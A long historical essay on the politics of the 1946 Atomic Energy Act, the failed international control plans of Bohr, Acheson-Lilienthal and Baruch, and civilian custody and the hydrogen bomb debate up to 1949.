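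The final Act kept some of the language of McMahon's December bill, which Garisto quotes as supporting "the dissemination of scientific and technical information relating to atomic energy". Those words appear as the second of two principles that the Commission was supposed to follow, in a section now devoted to control. According to Wellerstein, McMahon defended the mixture of dissemination and control by arguing that the need to find a policy between the two extremes would lead to rational discussion. Wellerstein is not impressed by this argument, and it does sound like a justification made after losing a vote.

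The April changes satisfied the War Department and most of the bill's critics on the right. The Senate passed the bill by voice vote on 1 June, without recorded opposition.

### The House vote

In the House the bill went to May's Military Affairs Committee, which held hearings from 11 to 26 June. The committee was unsympathetic to the bill, which had displaced its own. Helen Gahagan Douglas, a California Democrat who sponsored the bill in the House, had to defend even the revised Section 10 against the charge that it would give away the secret of the bomb. She answered that the American lead in weapons could only be temporary, but that the bill could preserve a lead in scientific research.

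The House made three notable changes:

- It put a military representative on the commission.
- It required the FBI to investigate everyone with access to Restricted Data.
- It raised the maximum penalty for betraying such data to death or life imprisonment.

The House passed the bill on 20 July by 265 votes to 79. The version it passed had an officer on the commission, so the vote is a poor measure of support for keeping soldiers off it, though histories often give it as the moment when civilian control won. Most of the 79 opponents did not think the bill too secretive. Wellerstein writes that this criticism came largely from writers in and around the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and that few legislators shared it by then.

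A conference of senators and representatives reconciled the two texts. TIME reported that the senators, led by Vandenberg, insisted on an all-civilian commission with the military in a liaison role, and that the House gave way. Vandenberg, who had alarmed the scientists in March, protected the provision they cared about most in July. The conference removed most of the other House amendments but kept the FBI investigations and the death penalty. Both houses accepted the result on 26 July, and Truman signed it on 1 August.

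### The two bills and the Act compared

| | May-Johnson bill, October 1945 | McMahon bill, December 1945 | Atomic Energy Act, August 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioners | Nine, part-time | Five, full-time | Five, full-time |
| Terms | Indefinite, with limits on removal by the President | No fixed terms | Two years for the first members, then staggered five-year terms |
| Serving officers | Could be administrator or deputy | No exemption for them | One post, Director of Military Application, which an officer had to fill |
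| Military advice | An advisory board on military applications | No separate committee | Military Liaison Committee, with a route of appeal to the President |
| Information | Broad security powers for the commission | "Dissemination of Information" | "Control of Information", with Restricted Data |

The Act did not explicitly require commissioners to be civilians. It barred them from any other employment, and older statutes already restricted military officers from holding civil posts. Congress waived those statutes only for the Director of Military Application. The War Department had wanted a broader exemption, so in legal terms the fight over "civilian control" was about how many posts a waiver should cover.

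Congress replaced the strong administrator with a general manager, appointed by the President with the Senate's consent, who would carry out such functions "as the Commission may direct". The scientists got what they wanted on this point, since the commissioners now held day-to-day authority and it was much harder for an officer to run the program on their behalf.

**Custody of weapons.** The President had to transfer all atomic weapons, their parts, and the factories and materials for making them to the Commission. The Commission needed his express consent, at least once a year, to make bombs. The armed forces would receive a weapon only if he directed the Commission to deliver one. So in January 1947 the Army gave up possession of the bombs as well as the laboratories. This was a larger change than the make-up of the Commission, and officers had more reason to resent it.

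The Act's research provisions favored university scientists. Congress told the Commission to distribute enough fissionable material for "widespread independent research", but never enough for anyone to build a bomb. Private laboratories could own production equipment if it was too slow to produce enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time. The Commission's research contracts could stop scientists from sharing information only where the law already did.

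Conant and Karl Compton had asked the War Department's lawyers for something similar in July 1945, so the insiders and the campaigners wanted much the same thing on this point. That isn't enough to credit the two men with the clause, because the need for a threshold is fairly obvious to anyone who thinks about university reactors.

**Penalties.** Accounts of the May-Johnson bill agree that scientists feared prison sentences of up to ten years for security violations, but they disagree about the fine. Gosling gives $100,000, and others give $10,000. The smaller figure may come from confusion with the final Act, which set a maximum of ten years and $10,000 for one of its lesser offenses.

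Whichever is right, the Act allowed harsher punishment. Someone who disclosed Restricted Data in order to harm the United States or help another country could get twenty years in prison and a $20,000 fine. A court could impose death or life imprisonment if the person intended to harm the United States and the jury recommended it. The same penalty applied to acquiring or tampering with Restricted Data, and to illegally making fissionable material or weapons, with the same intent.

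An ordinary scientist was safer than the headline penalties suggested, because the prosecution had to prove more than the disclosure itself. Even the lesser offense of disclosure required "reason to believe" that someone would use the data to injure the United States or to benefit a foreign nation. Careless talk at a seminar was not a crime under this section, and nobody could start a prosecution without the Attorney General's express direction.

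That physicist could still lose a job. The FBI had to report on the "character, associations, and loyalty" of anyone who wanted access to Restricted Data, and the Commission then had to decide whether access would endanger security. No jury took part, and nobody had to prove intent. People who already had access under the Army could keep it while their investigations were pending, but they would have to pass them too.

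### What "civilian versus military" left out

McMahon presented the dispute as one between civilian and military control. This was a good slogan because many Americans distrusted large standing armies and Congress had a long tradition of keeping soldiers under civilian authority. It also let people take a side without knowing anything about physics or the bill.

"Military control" was only a partly fair description of the May-Johnson bill. The bill would have moved the program out of the Army and given it to a commission with civilian members. Patterson testified that the War Department wanted to hand over the job, and he may well have meant it, because running a nuclear industry in peacetime was not an attractive task for the department. The bill allowed military control but did not require it. Whether officers dominated the program would have depended on whom the President appointed and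 on how much the part-time commissioners let the administrator do.

Still, the scientists were right to object, because when a law permits something that powerful people want, it often happens. Anyone who knew that Royall had defended reserved seats for officers in July would have been suspicious of the October bill. The scientists were suspicious of it without having seen the minutes.

Those minutes also show that a compromise was available from the start. George Harrison, chairing the meeting, suggested that the Military Board in the draft would probably protect the armed forces' interests well enough if the President could also turn the program over to them in a war or an emergency. This would have meant a commission without military officers, advised by a military board, and Congress adopted something close to it a year later after a bitter public fight. If Royall had accepted Harrison's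 suggestion, the scientists would have lost their best argument, and the bill's secrecy provisions might well have passed.

The slogan directed attention away from several other questions.

The most important was secrecy. A civilian agency can be as secretive as an army, and the civilians in Congress were at least as keen on secrecy as many officers. The scientists had originally objected both to secrecy and to who would sit on the commission. TIME reported in the autumn of 1945 that they disliked the May-Johnson bill's emphasis on secrecy, which they took to reflect an Army view of the atom as primarily a weapon. Because they had joined the two objections, Congress could make the commission civilian and keep the secrecy. Senators could vote for McMahon's bill as amended and truthfully say that they had chosen civilian control.

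The Act put civilians in charge of atomic energy but kept defense as the program's main purpose. Congress listed public welfare, the standard of living and world peace among the aims of atomic energy policy, but made them all subject to "the paramount objective of assuring the common defense and security". The civilian Commission would own the bomb factories, but its main customer would be the armed forces, and civilians could run the factories as enthusiastically as generals would.

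The Act also did not regulate the use of the bomb. *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, from The President and the Bomb, points out that people often cite the Act as the legal basis for the President's authority to launch nuclear weapons, though it contains nothing about using them. It gave the President broad power over making them and transferring them to the military. The scientists at Chicago had begun by asking who should decide whether to drop a bomb, and on what grounds, but a year of debate about atomic legislation produced no rule on the subject.

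The Act also hurt American allies. It barred the United States from sharing information on industrial uses of atomic energy with any other country until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed, and its rule on Restricted Data blocked other exchanges. Britain and Canada had contributed scientists and materials to the Project, and Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed on cooperation at Quebec in 1943. But that was an executive agreement, and wartime secrecy had kept it from the senators who wrote the Act. McMahon told Churchill in 1952 that there would have been no McMahon Act if the senators had known of the agreement. By then Britain was about to test its own bomb.

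### Who deserves the credit

Defeating the May-Johnson bill, writing its replacement and getting that replacement through Congress were separate jobs, and the scientists' share differs between them.

The scientists' best claim is to have defeated the May-Johnson bill. Before they protested, May planned to finish his hearings in a day. Afterwards he held another hearing and revised his bill, newspapers covered the quarrel, and members of Congress who knew nothing about atomic energy learned that many of the people who had built the bomb disliked the plan for controlling it. This last effect mattered because the War Department's case depended heavily on expertise, and Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence had backed it. Once hundreds of other project scientists disagreed in public, Congress could no longer treat the bill as a technical matter on which the experts agreed.

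Both the House and the Senate heard the scientists' protests. In the House, May controlled the only committee with jurisdiction, which gave the scientists a second hearing and amended the bill but still sent it forward. The bill died in the Senate, where Vandenberg had kept it away from the Military Affairs Committee. The comparison is rough, because Truman's change of mind hurt the bill in both houses, but it suggests that protest alone would have got the scientists only amendments, and that they needed a rivalry between committees to get a different bill.

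Congress would have wanted a permanent place in atomic policy even if no physicist had come to Washington. The Act gave it one by creating a joint committee, which Vandenberg had asked for in September 1945. The committee had nine members from each house and a right to be kept "fully and currently informed". The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* notes that nobody designed it to be as powerful as it later became.

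Accounts differ on who wrote McMahon's bill. TIME credited McMahon. Another account credits the Senate Military Affairs Committee, which makes little sense, since that was Johnson's committee and McMahon chaired a different one. The likeliest drafters are Newman and another lawyer, Byron Miller. Both worked for the Office of War Mobilization and Reconversion, an agency close to the White House that was managing the return to a peacetime economy. The Senate transcript lists Newman as special assistant to McMahon's committee. AIP's catalogue entry, *Byron S. Miller papers, 1941-1946*, lists drafts of the legislation among Miller's files, which is consistent with his having written them but doesn't prove it.

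The scientists also took part in this stage. Condon advised the committee, and the Atomic Scientists of Chicago had help from Edward Levi, a law professor. He argued that the government could not back a bill that, in words the Nuclear Museum quotes, "would constitute a judgement as to how research can be best carried out." But the scientists would have had objections and no bill without executive branch officials like Newman and Miller, who turned the protest into legal clauses and could reach the President. The scientists were therefore relying on insiders themselves, though that autumn they had complained about insiders who worked with the War Department.

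The campaign had mixed results in the spring of 1946. It probably helped to narrow the Vandenberg amendment, an achievement given how badly the spy story had damaged its allies, but it failed to stop Restricted Data, the FBI investigations or the death penalty. One explanation is that the scientists now had a bill they wanted to pass, McMahon's. In October they could oppose May's bill outright and lose nothing if it died. By April, killing McMahon's bill would have left the Army in charge for longer and perhaps revived May's, so they had to accept amendments they might have fought in somebody else's bill.

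McMahon deserves more credit than the scientists' admirers usually give him, and some of the blame for the act's secrecy provisions. He took up the issue before the scientists did, won the chairmanship, hired their allies and preserved the plan for an all-civilian commission in a committee that mostly did not share his views. He accepted the secrecy provisions to save that plan. If he had insisted on the original Section 10, Congress might have passed no law at all.

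The scientists were probably necessary to defeat the May-Johnson bill, but they could not have done it alone, and they had the least influence on the part of the law that would govern their own work. They also needed time to organize. If Vandenberg had let Johnson's bill go to the Military Affairs Committee on 3 October, and May had held only the one day of hearings he had planned, Congress might have voted before the Federation existed.

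## Whether either strategy could have achieved international control

The Atomic Energy Act applied only to the United States. Both insiders and campaigners thought the country would be safe only if other nations, above all the Soviet Union, accepted controls too. The Franck Report had already called for such an agreement, but the scientists did not get one. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough to produce it. If they are right, better tactics by the scientists would not have changed the outcome. Niels Bohr's attempt is the hardest to reconcile with this view, because he wanted to approach Stalin before the bomb existed.

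### Bohr's private approach

Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in September 1943 and joined the British mission to the Manhattan Project. Oppenheimer explained Bohr's thinking in a 1964 lecture at Los Alamos, and Meade (2023) reproduced the transcript in *J. Robert Oppenheimer*. Bohr expected the wartime alliance to break down after the war and an arms race to follow. He thought controls could work only in an "open world", where no country could hide anything that threatened the others, and he knew how hard the Soviet government would find this. So he wanted Roosevelt to raise the subject with Stalin while the two countries were still allies. Roosevelt could ask what each government would do if such a weapon became possible, and offer to share the peaceful benefits, without revealing how to build anything.

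The plan depended on timing. Bohr warned in a March 1945 memorandum that if the United States waited until its preparations were well advanced, its offer might have "the appearance of an attempt at coercion".

Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice, took Bohr's ideas to Roosevelt, and Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of British atomic work, took them to Churchill. Churchill saw Bohr in May 1944, but the meeting went badly and Bohr hardly got to speak. Roosevelt talked with him at length in late August, and Bohr left greatly encouraged.

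A few weeks later, on 18 or 19 September, Roosevelt and Churchill met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, and initialed a short agreement. They rejected "the suggestion that the world should be informed" about the bomb and wanted "the utmost secrecy" to continue. In the third paragraph, reproduced in *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), they called for enquiries into Bohr's activities. Oppenheimer thought they had largely misunderstood Bohr, who wanted a confidential talk with Stalin, not a public announcement.

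Other officials misunderstood Bohr too. Roosevelt summoned Vannevar Bush a few days after Hyde Park, mainly to ask whether Bohr was trustworthy and how Frankfurter had heard of a secret project. Bush (1944) wrote in *Bush's Memo of Conference* that he believed Bohr wanted immediate disclosure, a threat against Germany, and a peace that Britain and the United States would maintain by controlling the bomb together. That was close to the opposite of Bohr's plan. Bush worried that too close a partnership with Britain would damage relations with Russia, but could not tell the President because Churchill's scientific adviser was in the room.

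Bohr met both Roosevelt and Churchill, which no petitioner managed to do. But he spoke with each only once, and because of secrecy hardly anyone around them knew enough to correct a mistake. Even the Hyde Park agreement was hard to find. After Roosevelt died, Stimson had to ask the British for a copy, which Churchill sent in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

### The Acheson-Lilienthal Report

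The American government took up international control only after Hiroshima. In November 1945 Bush proposed reaching it in stages: countries would first share basic science, then accept inspections, and finally the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses. Byrnes adopted a version of this plan. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, he had noticed that the bomb was not making the Soviets easier to deal with. In December he went to Moscow, where Stalin agreed to set up a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission.

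The United States now needed a detailed proposal. In January 1946 Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, with Bush, Conant, Groves and John McCloy, a former Assistant Secretary of War. The committee gave the work to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency. Three others were company executives. Oppenheimer, the only physicist, wrote much of the report. Wellerstein, quoted by Los Alamos National Laboratory, judged that the report's philosophy came largely from Oppenheimer's beliefs about control.

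Barnard, Oppenheimer and their fellow consultants started by looking for a way to make inspection work, but *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) explains why they gave up on it as the main safeguard. A reactor that produces power also produces plutonium, so a country could legally do most of the work of making a bomb, and inspectors would have to guess its intentions. The inspectors would need to know as much as the engineers they were watching. A single uranium separation plant might need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. The consultants doubted that good scientists would take such a dreary job. They also thought that countries that suspected each other of cheating would have a strong reason to cheat too.

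The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own and run everything dangerous: uranium mines, the plants that made bomb material, and weapons research. This would make inspection much simpler, because any uranium mine outside the Authority would be a violation, whatever its owner planned to do with the ore. The plan relied on the physical fact that nobody could make a bomb without uranium, and on the belief that rich deposits were few enough to watch.

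Universities and companies could still use radioactive tracers, small research reactors and some power reactors running on "denatured" fuel, which the consultants thought would be very difficult to use in a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe note that denaturing of this kind is not technically possible, so safe work was harder to separate from dangerous work than it seemed.

The Authority would have no army capable of defending its plants, so it would spread them among several countries. If one country seized the plants on its territory, the others would have their own. The consultants therefore promised time to respond to a violation, and they accepted that a determined great power could still build bombs.

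Acheson's committee sent the report to Byrnes in secret in March. It soon leaked, and the State Department published it. In a foreword, Byrnes described it as a basis for public discussion and "not as a statement of policy". According to Wellerstein, people took it for the American position anyway, although Truman and Byrnes were not enthusiastic. The leak gave Oppenheimer's ideas a standing they might not have gained through private advice alone.

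Bohr was less pleased because he thought the plan focused too little on openness. He complained to Oppenheimer that it only called for action, whereas building the bomb had been an action.

### Baruch, Gromyko and the deadlock

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier in his mid-seventies, to present the American plan, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas. OSTI's *International Control*, a Department of Energy history, adds that he feared the published report would limit his freedom. He accepted most of the report but changed parts of it, and announced his version on 14 June 1946. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed a different plan five days later.

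| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch plan | Gromyko plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines and refineries | The Authority owns and runs them | Private industry has a larger role | Nations keep them |
| Punishment for violations | Not specified | Swift and certain | Each nation punishes its own violators |
| Security Council veto | Not discussed | Cannot protect violators | Stays in force |
| American bombs | Given up late in the process, at no fixed date | Given up once controls are working | Destroyed within three months |

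The consultants had avoided the subject of punishment because they did not want to suggest that they distrusted the Soviet Union. Baruch thought this dishonest. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he told the delegates, in a passage quoted in *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, an Australian diplomatic cable. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that some delegates privately called this "unrealistic".

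Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the veto hardly mattered. If a great power broke the treaty, the only serious punishment would be war, and other countries could go to war without a Security Council vote. They were probably right, so Baruch spent much of his effort on a point with little practical value. He had also told the American public that this point was essential, which left him little room to compromise.

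The order of the steps was a more serious problem. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, objected that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, its uranium resources and the state of its research, both unknown to the Americans. Baruch wanted a survey of resources first, while the United States kept its bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could learn what it wanted and then pull out. They treat this order as Baruch's change to the plan, but the consultants had also made raw materials the Authority's first job and had let the United States go on making bombs for the time being. A Soviet official therefore had good reason to dislike Oppenheimer's version too, though Baruch's was harsher.

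Gromyko asked the United States for much more trust. It would have to destroy its bombs before anyone could reliably check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*, a newspaper report from August 1946, says he insisted that Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that only cooperation between nations could guarantee control. The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, replied effectively that thirty countries had signed a protocol in 1925 against using gas or bacteria in war, but the major states had kept researching these weapons and building up large stocks, according to Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal*.

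The two sides disagreed for the rest of the year about whether controls or disarmament should come first. At the end of December the Commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still veto them in the Security Council, so they went no further. The talks dragged on until the United States and most of the Commission's members wanted to suspend them. In the Security Council, the Ukrainian delegate attacked the proposed suspension as an attempt to wreck the General Assembly's resolutions on banning atomic weapons.

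### The case that the United States missed a chance

People who think agreement was possible can point to many American mistakes. Roosevelt misunderstood Bohr, and Truman only hinted to Stalin about the bomb at Potsdam. Truman then gave the negotiations to Bernard Baruch, who knew little about atomic energy and filled his staff with friends who knew no more. The United States also tested atomic bombs at Bikini while the delegates were discussing the abolition of atomic weapons.

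The campaigners also made a mistake in how they divided their effort. The historian Barton Bernstein, whom Zaidi and Dafoe quote, found that American scientists put far more energy and thought into civilian control in 1946 than into analyzing the American plans for international control. The domestic fight also pushed conservatives in Congress closer to the military, which opposed both civilian and international control. The campaigners had a good reason to focus on civilian control, since Congress could pass a law that year, but this left them less time to notice the problems with Baruch's plan or Oppenheimer's.

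Secrecy did harm as well. Groves believed that the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and the industry to use it, and in 1948 he was still comparing the two countries to an oxcart and an automobile. Officials who expected a long monopoly, despite the campaigners' warnings, had little reason to give it up. But better information might not have helped. Zaidi and Dafoe think credible news of Soviet progress could have increased support for a preventive war instead.

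### What the Soviet archives show

In August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan, Stalin started a crash program to build a bomb. In *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center, 2020), the historian David Holloway discusses cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, most of them from the last three months of 1946.

The cables show that the Soviet position could change. In October Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, warned Molotov that the Soviet Union looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. On 7 November Molotov, who was in New York, proposed "special inspection bodies", and Stalin agreed two days later. So a scientist working inside the Soviet government seems to have influenced policy too.

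But the inspectors would have worked within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and Molotov was answering American criticism that his plan contained no controls. Holloway concludes that Stalin and Molotov took the negotiations seriously without necessarily thinking an agreement was possible or even desirable. They wanted to stop the United States from using its monopoly for political gain, and a reasonable counter-proposal helped them do that. The first Soviet reactor started up on Christmas Day, about a week before the vote.

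Gromyko wrote forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building a bomb, and that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. This is a recollection, not a record of what Stalin said at the time, but Gromyko was well placed to judge. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports that Boudreaux and colleagues read Soviet motives similarly, with the Soviet Union seeing the plan as a way to lock in American dominance.

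Stalin had grounds for this belief about Truman. The United States was sending its soldiers home and relied on the bomb to offset the much larger Soviet army in Europe. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by mid-1946 the administration had lost whatever hope it had for international control and was negotiating for propaganda.

Inspection was also a problem. If inspectors saw enough to reassure the Americans, they would also learn where the Soviet plants were, and the United States could then bomb them. The Soviets had reason to fear this. General Arnold, who had urged international cooperation in *One World or None*, was among the American generals who favored using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. International ownership would have reduced the number of inspectors, but someone would still have had to search the Soviet Union for uranium.

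### Would an earlier approach have worked?

The pessimists have a much stronger case about 1946. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report was more generous than Baruch's plan, but it would still have required Stalin to stop his program and open his country while the Americans kept their bombs for years. Wellerstein even thinks that many of Baruch's changes were astute, because later arms control agreements raised the same questions about violations and inspection. The changes that Zaidi and Dafoe think might have led to agreement are drastic, and no scientist could have brought them about. They include Stalin dying in the autumn of 1945 and the two countries having equal military power.

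The evidence about 1944 is thinner. The cables that Holloway discusses were sent after Hiroshima, so they cannot show how Stalin would have answered a private offer from an ally before his crash program began. Zaidi and Dafoe also rely mainly on American sources, as they acknowledge. Still, Bohr's plan required an open Soviet Union, which was probably the hardest thing anyone could have asked of Stalin, and Soviet spies were already getting him information about the bomb without his having to concede anything. Oppenheimer, who admired Bohr, said that nothing he knew of Stalin's behavior gave "any shred of hope". He thought an early approach might have done more good at home, by freeing Americans from their delusions about secrecy and their own power.

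That would have had some value, and asking Stalin would have given away little, since he already knew about the Manhattan Project. An early offer might also have made the Cold War somewhat less hostile, even if it had failed to prevent the arms race.

The insiders persuaded the United States government to propose giving up its most powerful weapon, and the campaigners helped make the idea respectable. But both groups could pressure only Washington, and the agreement also needed Stalin's consent. American scientists had no access to him, and Moscow had no free press or elected legislature through which they could influence him. Szilard wanted to write to Stalin directly, but he needed permission under the Logan Act of 1799, which restricts private diplomacy. He did not get it, so he published his appeal as an article, *To Stalin*.

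Bohr kept trying private approaches until 1948, when he asked George Marshall, by then Secretary of State, to offer an end to secrecy at the United Nations. Marshall did not make the offer. On 9 June 1950, sixteen days before the Korean War began, Bohr went public with an open letter to the United Nations, which the Nuclear Museum reproduces as *Bohr Letter to UN* (1950).

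## Whether civilian control and expert advice restrained weapons policy after 1947

By the summer of 1950, when Bohr published his open letter, there was little hope that an international authority would limit American weapons, so any limits would have to come from within the United States. The campaigners had won a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, and senior scientists advised it through the General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired. Both bodies had a say in how many bombs the country built and what kind.

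### Building bombs under civilian control

Lilienthal, who had chaired the consultants on international control, became the Commission's first chairman and hoped to show Americans the peaceful uses of the atom. But Oppenheimer recalled in 1954 that the Commission's scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee, had concluded early on, "with some melancholy", that its principal job was to provide good atomic weapons, and many of them.

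*Atomic Shield* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972), the official history of these years, describes an "inexorable shift" in the Commission's aims from the peaceful atom to national security. Hewlett and Duncan were the Commission's own historians, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate this. The weapons share of the work is hard to reduce to one figure, because the same reactors could make plutonium for bombs and isotopes for hospitals, but the sums give some idea. The Commission's research director had $10 million for fiscal year 1948, according to the Department of Energy's *Research*, which reproduces later chapters of the same history. That summer Los Alamos had plans for a new weapons laboratory costing $107 million over five years, although the Commission agreed to build only what was needed immediately. More than ten thousand construction workers were already expanding the plutonium works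 at Hanford.

Some of the scientists who had fought for the Commission were disappointed in it. Louis Ridenour, the physicist who had argued in 1946 that there was no defense against the bomb, wrote to Lilienthal in the spring of 1948 that the Commission was neglecting research for fear of offending conservatives in Congress and the armed forces. He added that he would have publicly attacked Groves long ago for doing the same.

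The stockpile grew every year. These totals come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*:

| Year | Weapons | Total explosive power (megatons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 |
| 1951 | 438 | 35.25 |
| 1952 | 841 | 49.95 |
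| 1953 | 1,169 | 72.80 |
| 1954 | 1,703 | 339 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 2,880 |
| 1956 | 3,692 | 9,189 |
| 1957 | 5,543 | 17,546 |
| 1958 | 7,345 | 17,304 |
| 1959 | 12,298 | 19,055 |
| 1960 | 18,638 | 20,491 |
| 1961 | 22,229 | 10,948 |

The U.S. stockpile peaked at 31,255 weapons in 1967, according to the Department of Energy's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Transparency* (2024). The weapons' power rose faster than their number because hydrogen bombs entered the stockpile in the mid-1950s. The average weapon had a force of about 62,000 tons of TNT in 1953 and more than three million tons in 1957.

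In 1947 the Commission was working hard to repair the run-down enterprise it had inherited, so the small numbers of that year are not evidence of restraint. In the spring of 1948 it tested new bomb designs in the Pacific. The first explosion was nearly twice as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb, and Los Alamos soon stopped making the old cores and prepared for mass production.

The Commission also could not judge how many bombs the country needed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff set the requirements, the President approved them, and the Commission produced the weapons. On 31 January 1950, two weeks before he left office, Lilienthal told the Secretaries of State and Defense that since 1947 the Commission had never received the information on which the military based its requirements. In 1949 Truman had ordered a review of the assumptions behind the requirements, but it had failed too. Lilienthal said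 that officials needed to examine these assumptions "if there was to be any substance to the principle of civilian control".

### Who kept the bombs

The Commission did better on custody, at least at first. Under the 1946 Act it held the finished bombs until the President ordered their release. In 1948 James Forrestal, the first Secretary of Defense, tried to get them for the armed forces.

The two sides made their arguments at a conference in New Mexico that May. Nichols, by then a general in charge of the armed forces' atomic weapons organization, argued that a commander needed control of every weapon in his plans, and that a bomb was reliable only if the people who would use it had maintained it. Norris Bradbury, Oppenheimer's successor at Los Alamos, avoided the politics and pointed out that the recent tests had made almost every component in the stockpile obsolete, so the bombs would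 keep coming back to the laboratory anyway.

The General Advisory Committee did not give the Commission the support it wanted. The committee's members generally preferred civilian custody, but Oppenheimer ruled that they could assess only the technical difficulties, and most of them thought the military could overcome those in time. They suggested transferring part of the stockpile to military custody. By following the insiders' rule that scientists should leave political questions to others, they weakened the side they favored.

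In late June the Soviet Union cut the land routes to Berlin, which made the military's case more urgent. Forrestal and Lilienthal took the dispute to Truman on 21 July. Forrestal had an aide read out a long memorandum while Truman squirmed in his chair, and Lilienthal spoke informally about civilian control. Truman's aide Clark Clifford had already told Lilienthal that the President was on his side. Two days later Truman told Forrestal that he had decided against transferring custody, and he publicly called it one of "the proper functions of the civil authorities".

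This was a real victory, won during a crisis that might have led to war. But it depended on Truman's convictions, and the Commission's control of the bombs was weaker than it sounded. Soldiers already guarded the storage sites. Lilienthal had reassured Forrestal that an order from the President could reach the weapons base in thirty minutes, and had admitted that the Commission could not keep custody of any bombs sent to England.

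Civilian custody lasted only while the bombs stayed in the United States. In April 1951, during the Korean War, Truman transferred nine of them to the Air Force, which Hewlett and Duncan call a "break in civilian custody". By the end of Eisenhower's presidency the armed forces held most of the stockpile. The President alone could still authorize the weapons' use, a power that Truman and his successors had their own reasons to protect.

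### The hydrogen bomb report

The most important test of inside advice came after the Soviet Union exploded an atomic bomb in August 1949. Some officials and scientists wanted to respond with a hydrogen bomb, then called the Super. It would use an ordinary atomic bomb, which splits heavy atoms, to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen whose atoms release energy when they fuse. Los Alamos had studied the idea since the war, but nobody yet knew how to make it work.

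On 5 October 1949 Lewis Strauss, a former investment banker and one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, sent his colleagues a memorandum calling for a "quantum jump" in weapons: the hydrogen bomb. David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman, asked Robert Oppenheimer to call a special meeting of the General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired. The Commission itself raised the larger questions with the scientists, asking whether the country would use a hydrogen bomb if it had one and what the weapon would be worth compared with ordinary atomic bombs.

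Eight of the nine members met from 28 to 30 October. The ninth, Glenn Seaborg, who had served on Franck's committee in 1945, was in Sweden, but he had written that he would need to hear good arguments before he could oppose the program. Lilienthal thought the others might have supported it too if Conant had not opposed it so firmly.

The General Advisory Committee (1949) began its report by asking for more weapons. It was dissatisfied with the production of bomb material, urged more work on atomic weapons for battlefield use, and wanted a new reactor that could make several useful materials. It then unanimously opposed an all-out effort on the Super.

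The committee's technical objections were that the bomb would probably need tritium, a scarce form of hydrogen that reactors would have to make, and that only building and exploding the device could show whether a design worked. Even so, the committee gave an "imaginative and concerted attack" a better than even chance of success within five years.

The larger objection was to the size of the explosion, which scientists could increase as much as they liked by adding deuterium once they could ignite it. An aircraft might carry a bomb hundreds of times as powerful as existing atomic bombs, and a ship could carry something larger still. A weapon that devastated hundreds of square miles would inevitably kill civilians, so using it would extend "the policy of exterminating civilian populations" much further than the atomic bomb had. It might not even cost less than atomic bombs for the same area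 destroyed.

The members disagreed about what the United States should promise, and attached two statements:

- **The majority annex.** Conant, Oppenheimer, Lee DuBridge, Oliver Buckley, Hartley Rowe and Cyril Smith wanted an unconditional commitment never to produce the bomb. They feared that it might become "a weapon of genocide" and that owning it would turn world opinion against the United States. Building it would not deter the Soviet Union from doing the same, and if the Soviets used one, the American stock of atomic bombs could retaliate about as effectively. By holding back, the United States could set an example and limit "the totality of war".
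- **The minority annex.** Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted Truman to say that it would be wrong to start developing it, and to invite other countries to join in a pledge not to build one. They thought such a pledge could work without inspectors, because other countries could probably detect a test.

Fermi and Rabi used harsher moral language than the majority, but their proposal was more practical. The Soviet government could accept or refuse it, and if it refused, Truman could reconsider. The majority said "never," which left him no next step. That was also a stronger position than Oppenheimer had taken a week before the meeting, when he wrote to Conant that opposing exploration of the weapon would be "folly," but that he feared the country would come to rely on it for its safety.

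### The case for building it

Ernest Lawrence, who had sat on the wartime Scientific Panel with Oppenheimer and Fermi, acted without waiting for a committee to ask his opinion. In early October he and Luis Alvarez, a physicist in his Berkeley laboratory, flew to Los Alamos to see Edward Teller, who had been interested in the Super since 1942. Teller told them that a program would need tritium, so they could help most by getting a suitable reactor built. By 10 October they were in Washington, having lunch with Brien McMahon.

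McMahon had sponsored the law that created the civilian Commission. He now chaired Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and became the most forceful advocate of the hydrogen bomb. He went through the scientists' arguments one by one in a five-thousand-word letter of 21 November, *Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President Truman*.

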